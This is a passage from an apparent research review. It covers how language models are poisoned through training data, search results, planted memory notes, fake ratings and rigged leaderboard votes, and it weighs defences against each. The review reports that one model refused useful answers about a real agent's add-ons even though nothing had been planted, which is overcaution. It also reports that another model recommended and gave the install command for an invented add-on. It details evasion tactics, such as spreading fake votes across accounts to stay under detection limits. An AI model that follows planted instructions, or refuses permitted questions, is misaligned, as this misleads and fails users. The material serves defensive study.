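The same kinds of filter worked well on older attacks. Both the judge and the word-count filter caught every example of a backdoor that used a strange inserted word. A judge given a description of the method also caught every example in two attacks that hid a code in ordinary-looking answers. Judges can therefore be useful when the text contains a known sign of an attack.

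One reason not to apply the *Phantom Transfer* result directly to web campaigns is that the main experiments used datasets in which every example was planted. Deleting some of these examples leaves a dataset that is still entirely planted, so the low detection rates are stronger evidence that the filters fail than the attack's survival is.

Second, success depended on the share of the data that was planted, unlike in Souly and colleagues' study. Planting 2,000 examples out of 5,000 worked as well as planting 4,000 out of 10,000. A contractor who supplies a company's tuning data could reach that 40% share, but someone who publishes web pages almost certainly couldn't.

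Propaganda pages also tend to state their claims openly, so a judge can look for those claims. But the judge would have to identify which claims are false, and in a data void there may be no reliable page to check them against. It would also have to distinguish articles that promote a claim from those that quote it to refute it. Neither Furukawa and Oprea nor Draganov and colleagues tested a judge on real propaganda mixed with ordinary news.

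### Comparison with verified examples

If investigators have already found some planted examples, a filter can look for others that resemble them. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested this on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as "cat" or "truck". Their method starts with a small set of images that an expert has verified as planted or clean. It then gives every other image *i* a suspicion score between 0 and 1:

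score(*i*) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *g<sub>j</sub>* e<sup>*τs<sub>ij</sub>*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> e<sup>*τs<sub>ij</sub>*</sup>

Here *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the similarity between image *i* and verified image *j*, and *g<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if image *j* is planted and 0 if it's clean. *τ* controls how much more the closest matches count. If *τ* is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to one planted example and 0.6 to each of two clean ones, its score is about 0.91, even though the clean examples outnumber the planted one.

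On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the method found at least 480 of 500 planted images in every test of attacks without a trigger. It discarded less than 2% of the training data, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time.

The weak point is verifying that data is clean. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of planted images that had subtle changes but correct labels. A single planted image among 100 supposedly clean ones in the verified set made one earlier detector perform worse than guessing.

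Verification may be easier for a known propaganda campaign. CheckFirst's collection of Pravda articles could supply millions of examples from a known publisher. But because the network copies its articles from other sources, a filter trained on them would probably also flag the original news stories. It might also miss a new campaign on another subject.

### Properties that an attack needs

An attacker who knows what a filter looks for can often change the planted text to avoid it. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) therefore look for properties that an attack can't lose without becoming weaker. They reason that a small planted set has to repeat some pattern and that its examples have to push the model in the same direction.

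*TraceGuard* looks for planted examples in training data, and was tested on models that learn from images paired with text. If an attacker attaches the same false phrase to many different pictures, the captions will resemble one another more than the pictures do. *TraceGuard* measures six features of this kind, including how common a phrase is and whether removing it makes a caption fit better with those of similar images. It then looks for examples that rank highly on several combinations of these features.

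Across 19 versions of the attacks, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the planted examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 versions, the attack's measured effect after training was at most 1%. However, Li and colleagues found attacks that evaded the filter by adapting to it, and the filter removed data even when nothing had been planted.

The method wouldn't transfer easily to ordinary web text. Five of its six features compare images with text, so only the frequency of repeated phrases could still be used. News sites also repeat phrases often, and a campaign can use a language model to reword its own.

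A campaign can't remove the claim itself, so a developer could group pages by meaning and look for claims that appear on many pages but come from few independent sources, much as researchers do when looking for coordinated channels. Agency stories would cause false alarms here too, so the developer would still need to check who published the pages.

### Searching a trained model for backdoors

Sometimes investigators can't search the training data, either because it is no longer available or because they downloaded the model without it. They then have to inspect the model itself.

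*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) illustrates why planted documents are difficult to find. A small model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Planted training examples also teach it to agree with the wrong suggestion whenever a certain short phrase comes before the question. Without the phrase, its accuracy stays at about 88%, so ordinary tests don't reveal the planted behavior.

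An auditor can't find the trigger by guessing, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>45</sup> possible nine-token phrases. Some defences avoid guessing by comparing the model with a clean version or by using examples of the planted data. *ToxScreen* (2026) notes that a real auditor may have neither, and releases a set of poisoned models for testing detection methods under those conditions.

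*Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French and English models with harmless triggers planted during pretraining for the same purpose. The triggers made the models switch languages and worked more than 98% of the time in the versions with 8 billion and 24 billion weights.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) then examined how one of these triggers worked inside the 8-billion-weight model, and found that its signal travelled separately from the model's normal representation of language. A detector that looked for signs of French in the model's middle layers, before any French appeared in the output, would miss that signal.

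Asking a model questions can reveal poisoning when there is no trigger. Draganov and colleagues asked their tuned models about their favourite things and had GPT-5 judge whether something seemed off. GPT-5 flagged every test of the standard pro-Reagan attack, but also 30% of tests of an unpoisoned model. The method did much worse on models with a backdoor. Petri, a tool in which one model questions another at length, hardly distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one, with or without a backdoor.

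A secret trigger wouldn't help most propagandists, because ordinary users would never type it. A planted belief affects anyone who asks about the subject, so auditors can find it by checking the model's answers, without access to its weights, if they ask about the right subject.

### Tracing an answer back to its source

Once an audit has found a suspicious answer, a developer can search the training data for its source. The simplest way is to look for the same wording, which works best when the answer contains something distinctive, such as an invented name or a translation error. Outsiders can search public archives such as Common Crawl, but they usually can't tell which pages a company's filters kept.

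If the model has learned a claim from many reworded pages, the developer needs a way to estimate each page's influence. One approach starts with the gradient, a list of how much each weight would have to change to make a piece of text more likely. For a small training step of size *η* on document *d*, the change in the log-probability of answer *a* is approximately

Δ log *p*(*a*) ≈ *η* (*g<sub>a</sub>* · *g<sub>d</sub>*)

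where *g<sub>a</sub>* and *g<sub>d</sub>* are the gradients for the answer and the document. If they point in similar directions, training on the document makes the answer more likely. *TraceGuard* uses a related analysis to explain why planted examples have to reinforce one another, although the filter itself doesn't calculate gradients.

Running this calculation on a whole web crawl would mean computing a gradient for every document, which takes about as much compute as training on all of them once more. So a developer would first need a shortlist of documents. The result is also only approximate, because the gradients change during training.

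A list of the most influential individual pages could also miss a campaign. If 1,000 reworded articles each made the model slightly more likely to repeat a claim, each one's influence might be too small to stand out, and removing any one of them would change almost nothing. Adding up the influence of all pages from one site, or all pages that make the same claim, would be more informative.

The developer could check the result by training two small models, one with the suspected pages and one without, as Graf and colleagues did with their planted comments. If only the first model favoured the claim, the pages could have caused the suspicious answer. But a small model may respond differently from a large one, especially after tuning, and repeating the test at full size would mean paying for the whole training run again.

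## Can planted pages be caught when a model searches?

A planted page that never enters a training set can still change a chatbot's answer if the chatbot finds it by searching. Defences against planted pages do well in tests where most pages on a subject are honest, but they mostly fail where a campaign has written nearly all the pages a search can find.

### From question to answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which liver supplement works best. The model writes a search query, and a search engine returns a ranked list of results, each with an address, a title, a short excerpt and often the page's text. A second program, called a reranker, may reorder the list and keep only the top few. The system adds those pages to the prompt, and the model either answers or searches again.

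Planted pages don't change the model's weights, so they can affect answers as soon as the search engine has indexed them. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese consumer-rights broadcast from March 2026 about a service that publishes promotional pages for AI assistants to find. Within days, the service got major assistants to recommend a product that didn't exist.

### Why a few pages are enough

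*PoisonedRAG* (2024) made this problem well known. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents.) In its experiment, the attacker added five texts per target question to a database of about 2.7 million, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of those questions. Five texts were enough because the model read only the few passages that best matched the question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later reported a successful attack with a single planted text per question.

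A planted page has to outrank other pages in search before a model will read it. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) points out that most studies of pages tuned for AI answers skip this step and hand the model a set of documents that includes the tuned page. Their success rates therefore apply only once a page has been found. Getting found is hard for a popular question, but on a topic few people have written about, there may be only three relevant pages online, and the search will return them whoever wrote them.

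In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced up to three of the ten search results with planted ones and checked whether the model recommended the planted product or service. The manipulation's success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

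Agreement between sources mattered most. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the target in 39% of cases with one planted source, 55% with two different sources, and 77% with three. Repeating a single source or moving the planted results up or down the list made almost no difference.

Text hidden in a page's code rarely worked. Across all models, hidden instructions succeeded 0.3% of the time and hidden false facts 2.4%. A provider could remove such text by comparing the page's code with what a browser displays, but most of the attacks this stopped would have failed anyway.

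### Blocking known domains

The simplest defence is to drop every search result whose address is on a blocklist. This takes almost no computation per query, but it misses copies on other sites, which may be why blocking 191 sites in GDI's trial didn't clearly change Claude's answers.

Tang and colleagues showed how large this gap can be. They paid a commercial vendor to publish two articles about a fictitious company. Starting from the accounts that posted the articles, they identified a network of 3,755 accounts on three Chinese publishing platforms. They then asked nine live assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, shopping questions and traced the pages the assistants cited.

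Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the 1,580 cited pages that could be retrieved. Adding pages elsewhere that had a matching title or a network account's byline raised the share to 7.2%. A complete list of the network's accounts would therefore have missed more than a third of the pages in that 7.2%. Counting every page that named the client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages are honest coverage.

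Blocking whole domains is also too broad when a campaign uses a shared platform. Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, cited the network most, and 18% of the pages it cited came directly from network accounts. Most of this exposure came through Baijiahao, Baidu's own publishing platform, which supplied 27% of all Wenxin's citations. Blocking Baijiahao would also remove its honest writers, so a blocklist has to name individual accounts, which turn over quickly. On Bilibili, another platform, 56% of the accounts that joined the network in 2025 had published no paid articles in the last 60 days of the study. Listing a retired account still blocks its old articles, which stay online, but doesn't block the account that replaces it.

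### Answering from each page separately

An ordinary system puts all the retrieved pages into one prompt, where a single planted page can control the answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed RobustRAG, which makes the model answer separately from each page or small group of pages, so a planted page can affect only one of these answers. The system then counts the keywords across the answers and uses only the common ones to write the final answer.

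In tests on three models from around 2023, RobustRAG cut the success rate of attacks from over 90% to about 10%. On a set of questions about recent news, it answered 71% correctly without an attack. For 38%, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the planted text said, which ordinary testing can't show. Most of their tests had one planted passage among ten.

A simple vote shows where this approach stops working. Suppose someone asks whether an army has captured a particular village, the search returns ten pages, and each page that addresses the question gets one vote:

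| Honest pages that answer | Honest pages that don't mention it | Planted pages | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 3 | Honest, 7 to 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | Planted, 6 to 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | Planted, 3 to 2 |
| 0 | 9 | 1 | Planted, 1 to 0 |

In the last two rows, most of the pages are honest, but the vote still fails because of a data void, where most of the honest pages contain nothing about this village. For the vote to work, Xiang and colleagues say, useful honest pages have to outnumber planted ones, since otherwise even a person relying on those pages couldn't answer correctly.

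The vote quickly becomes less reliable as fewer honest pages address the question. Suppose there are seven honest pages and three planted ones. If each honest page independently has an 80% chance of addressing the question, the honest pages win the vote 97% of the time. At 60%, they win 71% of the time, and at 30%, only 13%.

Counting keywords also discards much of what the pages contain. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a second model to compare the answers drawn from each page separately, then keeps the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict one another. The first model writes its final answer from the full text of those pages. If the contradiction checks were perfect, the group would contain all the honest pages and no planted ones whenever fewer than half the pages were planted. The paper's proof for imperfect checks covers only cases where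 at most a fifth of the pages are planted.

This table shows how accurately GPT-4o-mini answered a standard set of factual questions from ten retrieved pages, one of which could carry a planted instruction:

| System | No attack | Planted page ranked first | Planted page ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

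ReliabilityRAG loses almost no accuracy when there is no attack, which makes it much easier to justify in a product. But for ten pages, it needs ten separate answers and 45 comparisons before the model can start on the final answer.

Both systems are better suited to factual questions than to recommendations. Honest reviewers often disagree about the best bicycle, while articles paid for by one manufacturer all recommend the same brand. If six reviewers favour six different brands and three paid articles favour the same one, the paid articles could be the largest group without a contradiction. Shen and colleagues expect a planted recommendation to stand out by contradicting the honest pages, which only works if the honest pages are reasonably consistent with each other.

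### Weighting pages by reputation

A provider can also weight some pages more heavily than others. One version of ReliabilityRAG draws repeated small samples from 50 search results, with each result 10% less likely to be drawn than the one above it. The top page is about 175 times as likely to be drawn as the last. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 68.6% both without an attack and with a planted page in last place, but it fell to 60.8% when the planted page was in first place.

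The two research groups disagree about whether search rank can be trusted. Shen and colleagues argue that search companies have worked to resist manipulation for more than two decades, so a high rank is hard to fake. Xiang and colleagues treat ranks and timestamps as things an attacker can control. Each view seems right for some queries. Reaching the top for "best phone" is hard, but the French Pravda site reached the top for an obscure query about Palestine.

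A page's search rank can also reflect the platform's reputation more than the writer's. The median Bilibili account in the network Tang and colleagues studied had nine followers, but its articles were on a large site that search engines index. They recommend judging the account's history as well as the site. That should catch many of these accounts, since 68% of those in the main Bilibili group published a paid article as their first post. It would be less effective against the 69 accounts that the network revived after at least a year of inactivity.

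### Are the sources independent?

Several agreeing sources persuade models much better than one does, so it's worth checking whether they are really separate. Two of Wenxin's answers to the researchers described one maker as the "king" of road bikes, with four "queens" below it. The maker was a client of the network, and 188 accounts had published 1,185 articles naming it. One of the two answers cited two pages on different sites for the claim, and those pages shared a passage of 2,630 characters.

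Tang and colleagues recommend collapsing such copies before the model reads them, so that pages from one coordinated group count as one source. In the village example, if the six planted pages were copies of each other, the vote would change from 6–4 for the campaign to 4–1 against it. But if the four honest pages had reprinted the same agency report, they would collapse too, leaving a tie. Independence checks therefore work best when honest reporters gather their own information.

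Nobody seems to have measured how much collapsing copies would improve a live assistant's answers, but there is evidence that a provider could find the groups. Tang and colleagues' rule flagged accounts that promoted several clients, copied titles from one another, or posted about a client on the same day as other accounts. The rule had a precision of 92.3% and found 92.3% of the network accounts when checked against one person's labels for a sample of Bilibili accounts. A platform could run these checks in advance rather than during each search.

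The checks may also last longer than filters based on an article's format. After the March broadcast used ranked lists as its example, the share of the network's Bilibili articles with ranking titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. Shared title templates and copying between platforms, often within the hour, still revealed the network.

### What can a chatbot do in a data void?

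Two questions in the *GEOHunter* study illustrate how much an independent record helps models resist planted pages. One of the network's clients was a stock-advice firm that a regulator had penalised. The network had published articles defending its clients, but 19 of 25 answers about the firm still mentioned the penalty. When the researchers asked which companies were good at getting brands into AI answers, a subject on which those companies publish a great deal, 21 of 25 answers named at least one company that the network promoted.

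Shi and colleagues think data voids are often impossible to eliminate, so a provider needs a rule for how the model answers questions that fall in one. The rule could require, for example, at least three independent sources before the model states a claim as fact. That would stop the single planted page in the village example, but the model would refuse more often.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) notes that a system can cut successful attacks by refusing everything, so it sets a minimum accuracy that any defence has to maintain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that resisted every attack in Chen and colleagues' main test. But when they asked it about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI agent, without planting any pages, it gave no useful answer in any of ten cases, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons altogether. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten properly. When planted pages were added, however,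 it recommended an invented add-on every time and supplied the command to install it.

A better answer in a void would give the claim and its source, such as "only the Russian defence ministry has said this". This requires the model to detect that its sources trace back to one party, which again depends on checking whether they are independent.

Asking the model to review its own answer is unlikely to be enough. When an attack on a technology question succeeded, models rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average. A separate model that saw only the question and the answer gave them 0.30.

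### Pages written for machines

An industry has grown up around generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing pages so that AI systems will cite them. *AgenticGEO* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that learns which rewriting strategies suit each page and applies them automatically. A provider could try to detect pages rewritten this way.

*GEO-Bench* (2026) tested a language model as a detector. With its threshold set to flag 6% of unedited pages, the model caught about 75% of pages with added quotations or statistics, but only 10% of those rewritten in a more authoritative tone. If one in ten search results had been edited, about 58% of flags would be correct when the edits added quotations or statistics, and about 16% when they made the tone more authoritative.

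Filters that look for unnatural text catch the near-gibberish strings that some older attacks used, but they don't help against rewritten pages, because most rewriting makes a page more predictable.

Training a reranker on pairs of pages gives better results. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used 36 examples to train one to rank the original version of a page above its rewritten version. The full defence, GEO Defender, also adds advice drawn from earlier successes and failures to the model's prompt. Across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, GEO Defender reduced the share of answers that used the rewritten page from 50.3% to 6.2%. A general warning about manipulated sources reduced it only to 47.0%.

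GEO Defender also worked against four rewriting methods absent from its training examples, and the models kept using the other pages about as much as before. On GPT-5.5, the reranker alone accounted for most of the reduction, cutting use of the rewritten page from 45.5% to 10.1%.

However, the test counted every rewritten page as an attack, even though the rewriting kept the facts intact. All the honest pages were in their original form. The test therefore shows that GEO Defender can push down optimised pages, but not that it can tell a propagandist's page from a hospital's page optimised in the same way. That distinction will matter more as more honest publishers optimise their pages.

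### When does optimisation become manipulation?

Li and colleagues say that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent, not in mechanism. This makes the two hard to tell apart. AgenticGEO's developers, for instance, present it as a way to improve a page's quality, but GEO Defender's training examples include AgenticGEO's output as attacks.

It is also hard to separate manipulation from ordinary search optimisation by checking whether a page's claims are true. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a shop that claims to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones" because people search for those words. Matching a page to likely searches is normal practice, and a provider that wanted to penalise the claim might have to find out whether it was true.

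Filtering pages by title format works no better. In Tang and colleagues' study, 86% of the cited pages with any possible link to the network had titles that ranked products or asked which to buy, but so did 49% of the other cited pages. Dropping every page with such a title would therefore also remove about half of the unconnected pages.

Disclosure is a more workable test. Chinese law requires advertising to be identifiable, so an unlabelled article that promotes a paying client is covert advertising even if it is accurate. A provider applying this standard wouldn't have to judge whether a supplement works or which bicycle is best, but it would still need evidence of payment or common control. A brand may also have bought publicity without knowing that the agency would use almost 200 accounts.

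The same test would cover the invented Hanover Institute, which hid an interested party behind a neutral name, but not the Russian foreign ministry, which publishes its own views on its own website. That seems right for deciding what counts as a manipulation campaign, but it doesn't settle whether a chatbot should rely on the ministry for facts.

### Who decides what goes on an exclusion list?

In practice, the company that runs the search index or the chatbot ultimately decides which sites to trust. It can use governments' sanctions lists, ratings from companies that assess news sites, or lists from researchers who track particular networks. A sanctions list records a government's decision about an organisation, while a researcher's list may record only that two sites share an operator.

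In the Latvian election study, a blocklist limited to the Pravda network would have left 99% of the links to hostile-state sources in place. A blocklist of every outlet that a hostile state owns or influences would have removed them all, including links to the Russian foreign ministry's statements when a user wanted to know Russia's official position. For openly published sources, naming the outlet in the answer may be better than excluding it, but the assistants in that study rarely did this.

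Some companies also have a commercial interest in which sources they exclude. Baidu would have to exclude accounts on its own publishing platform, which supplies over a quarter of Wenxin's citations. An outside auditor could check whether Baidu applies the same rules to its own platform as to its competitors'.

If the company published its list of excluded sites, the publisher of a wrongly excluded site could find out and appeal. A campaign's operator could also see which addresses to abandon, but can already learn that by asking the chatbot a few questions about the campaign's stories. The company could tell each excluded publisher the reason while keeping its detection methods private. Giving reasons matters most in small languages, where removing one honest site could create a new data void.

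## Can planted memories and fake ratings be detected?

An exclusion list controls which pages a chatbot reads, but not the notes it keeps about a user or the ratings people give its answers. Planted notes are fairly easy to recognise, at least when they contain instructions. Fake ratings are much harder to detect, because a manipulator can spread them over many accounts or hide them among honest ratings.

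### "Summarize with AI" buttons

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described how companies were using buttons on their websites to plant notes in chatbots' memories. Most major chatbots accept links that contain a pre-written prompt. When a visitor clicks a "Summarize with AI" button, the link opens the visitor's own chatbot and enters the prompt. These prompts asked for a summary of the page, but also told the chatbot to remember the company as a trusted source. A chatbot that saved this note could favour the company weeks later, in a conversation about something else.

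The researchers found the prompts by reviewing links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. They counted at least 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts contained instructions to save whole passages of advertising copy. The researchers traced the practice to free software, including website plugins, promoted by its makers as a way to get cited by AI.

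Microsoft says its Copilot assistant filters known patterns of planted instructions, separates the user's instructions from outside content, and lets users view and delete saved notes. Some attempts that had worked earlier no longer did. But the researchers don't report how many of the 50 prompts succeeded in any chatbot, so the count measures attempts rather than successes.

They also published searches that companies can run on their own email, chat messages and click records. The searches look for links to a chatbot whose prompt contains words such as "remember", "trusted", "future" or "cite". This method has several blind spots:

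- The 60-day review covered email, so it missed links that appeared only on websites. To find those, a company would have to run similar searches on other records, such as browser history or web traffic logs.
- The keywords are English, and a prompt can ask for the same thing in other words.
- A click doesn't show that the chatbot saved anything. Someone has to check the memory itself.
- An instruction hidden in a document or web page, which the chatbot reads while doing something else, never appears in a link.

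The searches will also produce false alarms. For example, they would match a shared link that asks a chatbot about the future of solar power. Microsoft gives no false positive rate. The finding that every sender was an ordinary business may partly reflect where the researchers looked, since company newsletters are a natural place for such links.

### Why planted notes are easier to catch than slanted articles

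Unlike a slanted article, a planted instruction has to include a command for the chatbot to carry out later and, usually, the name of whoever benefits. It also has to pass through a particular place, such as the prompt in a link or the list of saved notes, whereas a slanted article could be anywhere on the web.

A provider can't tell from the wording alone whether "Remember that I trust this newspaper" is a real preference or a planted one, because people do ask chatbots to prefer certain sources. But the provider can record whether the user typed the request or it came from a link, and could ask for confirmation before saving anything the user didn't type. Neither step is possible with an article in a web crawl.

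A provider could also compare saved memories across users, much as investigators compare Telegram channels. If thousands of people had saved nearly the same sentence about one software company, it would likely have come from a shared button, because people who really trusted the company would express that in different ways.

False facts are harder to detect than instructions. A note saying that the user's employer has already chosen a certain supplier looks like any other saved detail, and only the user would know it was wrong.

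### How many fake ratings does it take to change an answer?

Developers can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to tune a model, as OpenAI did for the flattering update it later withdrew. The coin-flip experiments by Hillel and colleagues give some idea of how many fake ratings it would take to plant a claim. In one test, they tuned a model on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them planted, to make it treat an invented animal as real. On multiple-choice questions, the model chose the planted claim 51–65% of the time, up from 5%.

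In another test, 100 planted ratings made the model more likely to choose false financial headlines. Even when the researchers added 10,000 ordinary ratings, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before any tuning. As with the backdoors planted in pretraining data, the number of planted examples seemed to matter more than their share of the total.

However, people rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions about the animal or the headlines, the model went back to its original answers, even when 40% of up to 5,000 ratings were planted. When 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were planted, it gave the planted answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant, appearing in 60% of open-ended answers after only 200 planted ratings. The researchers suggest it's easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how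 to do than to make it accept a new claim. A propagandist would therefore need far more than a few hundred ratings, at least with this method and models of this size.

The study didn't test any defences. One possible defence is to ignore ratings on answers that repeat a sentence from the user's own prompt, since that is how the attacker gets the model to produce the false claim. This would also discard some honest ratings, such as those on proofreading. Looking for identical prompts wouldn't be enough, because the attack worked at least as well with varied wording.

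### Votes on a public leaderboard

Public votes also determine which models look best. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names and adds the vote to a public ranking. A high rank attracts customers and investors. The votes can also affect future models, because Arena shares conversation data with developers who test unreleased models on the site, according to its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

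Arena gives each model a score, *s*, chosen to fit all the votes as well as possible under the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Equal scores give each model a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of about 1.39 gives the stronger model an 80% chance.

Anonymity is supposed to stop people from voting for a favourite. But Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, could recognise most models' answers with over 95% accuracy, using little more than word counts. They then simulated an attacker who votes whenever the target model seems to be present and otherwise abstains. The simulation started from about 1.7 million real votes:

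| Change in the target's rank | Fake votes | Comparisons viewed |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker has to view so many comparisons because the site picks the models, and any given model rarely appears. *InterPol* (2026) finds that identifying the models more accurately can reduce the number of comparisons needed.

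Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that attackers can rig rankings more efficiently by also voting in comparisons that don't include the target model. These votes can move the target because every model's score depends on all the others. In simulations with 20,000 comparisons, voting in all of them raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only for the target.

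A leaderboard with more votes is harder to manipulate. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that the number of fake votes needed grew roughly in line with the number of real ones. This makes a small, specialised leaderboard an easier target than Arena's main one, which has more than 5 million votes.

All these attacks were simulations. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it wasn't aware of any real attempt to manipulate its ranking.

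### The test for a suspicious voter

A platform can compare each person's votes with what the crowd's preferences predict. The version tested by Huang and colleagues adds up how surprising the votes are:

*S* = −2 Σ ln *p<sub>i</sub>*

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of ordinary voters who would have made the same choice as this voter in comparison *i*. The platform then simulates many honest voters and flags anyone whose total is higher than 99% of theirs.

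Suppose a voter sees 20 comparisons, and in each one 80% of people prefer the stronger model. A vote for the stronger model adds 0.45 to the total, and a vote for the weaker one adds 3.22. About 1% of honest voters would choose the weaker model nine or more times, so the platform flags anyone who does.

| Voter | Typical votes for the weaker model | Total surprise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4 | 20.0 | Passes |
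| Biased in 4 comparisons, honest in 16 | 7 | 28.3 | Usually passes |
| Biased in 10, honest in 10 | 12 | 42.2 | Flagged |
| Biased in all 20 | 20 | 64.4 | Flagged |

The voter with four biased votes would exceed the limit only about one time in five. Someone who voted twice, both times for the weaker model, could never be flagged, because 4% of honest voters would do the same. An attacker who needed 3,127 fake votes could therefore avoid the test by casting two from each of 1,564 accounts.

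Hiding fake votes among honest ones also works. If the target appears in one comparison out of 65 and the attacker votes honestly in the rest, the account would typically have to vote about 5,700 times before its total crossed the limit, though that many votes would itself look strange. The early data in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cover 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users, an average of fewer than three each. A platform could therefore cap the number of votes per account without inconveniencing many honest people, but it would have very little evidence about most users.

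Chiang and colleagues proposed an earlier version of the test, which turns each vote into a p-value, combines them, and checks the total at five random points in a user's first 100 votes. In a small trial, it caught 13 of 25 users with abnormal behaviour and wrongly flagged one of 25 normal users. At those rates, if one voter in 100 were a manipulator, about 12% of flagged users would be manipulators. The abnormal users were also easier to catch than real manipulators would be, since they had typed "hi" a hundred times or entered nonsense, and weren't trying to avoid detection.

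The published formula also gives every vote for the first model in a pair a p-value of 1, however unpopular the choice, so the test can detect bias in only one direction. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing answers to scientific questions, adopted the same formula.

None of these tests is easy to apply to thumbs-up clicks inside a chatbot. Thousands of people may compare the same two models on a leaderboard, but each private conversation is nearly unique, so a developer would have to predict how an ordinary user would have rated that answer.

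### Defences and what gets past them

Min and colleagues tested three defences. The simplest suspended anyone who made the same choice 100 times in a row. It removed 80% of the gain made by an attacker who abstained whenever the target was absent, but an attacker who chose at random instead would avoid suspension.

The suspicious-voter test caught attackers who voted at random but was much less effective against those who sometimes voted like everyone else. When about 20% of the votes in one attack were normal, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.

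The third defence discarded any vote for a model that had less than a 30% chance of winning, whichever account cast it. The attackers who voted on every comparison still gained six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the most lenient filter. In the example with 20 comparisons, this rule would also discard a fifth of all honest votes. It could keep an underrated model from rising by discarding the votes that showed it was underrated.

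An attacker can imitate ordinary voters by voting in line with the public ranking. Huang and colleagues suggest adding random errors to the published scores, so that anyone who copies them votes differently from real users. Larger errors make copying easier to detect but also make the leaderboard less accurate for honest readers.

An attacker can manipulate rankings with honest votes alone. Fleisig and colleagues simulated people who wrote prompts in languages where the target model did well and then voted for the better answer. This moved some models up by as many as 15 places, and as few as 500 prompts had an effect. The suspicious-voter test can't detect this because each vote matches what other people would choose. Giving each language equal weight would help, but an attacker could choose prompts by some less obvious characteristic.

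Other defences make fake votes more expensive. Huang and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need only about $440, mainly to train the software that recognises the target, if the site had no protection. Their model of the total cost is:

cost = ⌈*N*/*m*⌉ × (price of an account) + *N* × (price of an action) + (cost of recognising the target)

where *N* is the number of actions and *m* the number that the site allows per account. With a limit of 100 comparisons per account, the attack that took 206,000 comparisons would require 2,060 accounts. If every one of those comparisons also needed a new prompt, at the researchers' estimate of $2.20 each, the attacker would pay about $450,000. But if the site rejected repeated prompts only when someone voted, the attacker could reuse a prompt until the target appeared, and the 3,127 votes would cost only about $6,900.

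### What has Arena changed?

When Huang and colleagues published their study in January 2025, Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, limits on use and a check for malicious users. It also discarded votes when an answer revealed the model's name. At the time, the site was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors.

Arena's best-documented changes since then concern developers. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to appeal to voters. Arena responded that Meta should have made this clearer and that Arena was updating its rules (quoted in Willison, 2025). Under the April 2026 policy, a developer that launches a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the same model to the public. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

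The policy also requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard, but this minimum is low enough that fake votes could still affect a new model's score. If 900 honest votes were evenly split and 100 fake ones all favoured the model, its win rate would be 55% instead of 50%. Arena may also show new models more often, which would give an attacker more chances to vote for them.

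The policy doesn't describe any checks on voters. Arena may keep any checks private so that manipulators can't adapt, but then outsiders can't judge how well they work. The company does publish its ranking code and some of its data.

### Publishing how many fake votes a ranking can survive

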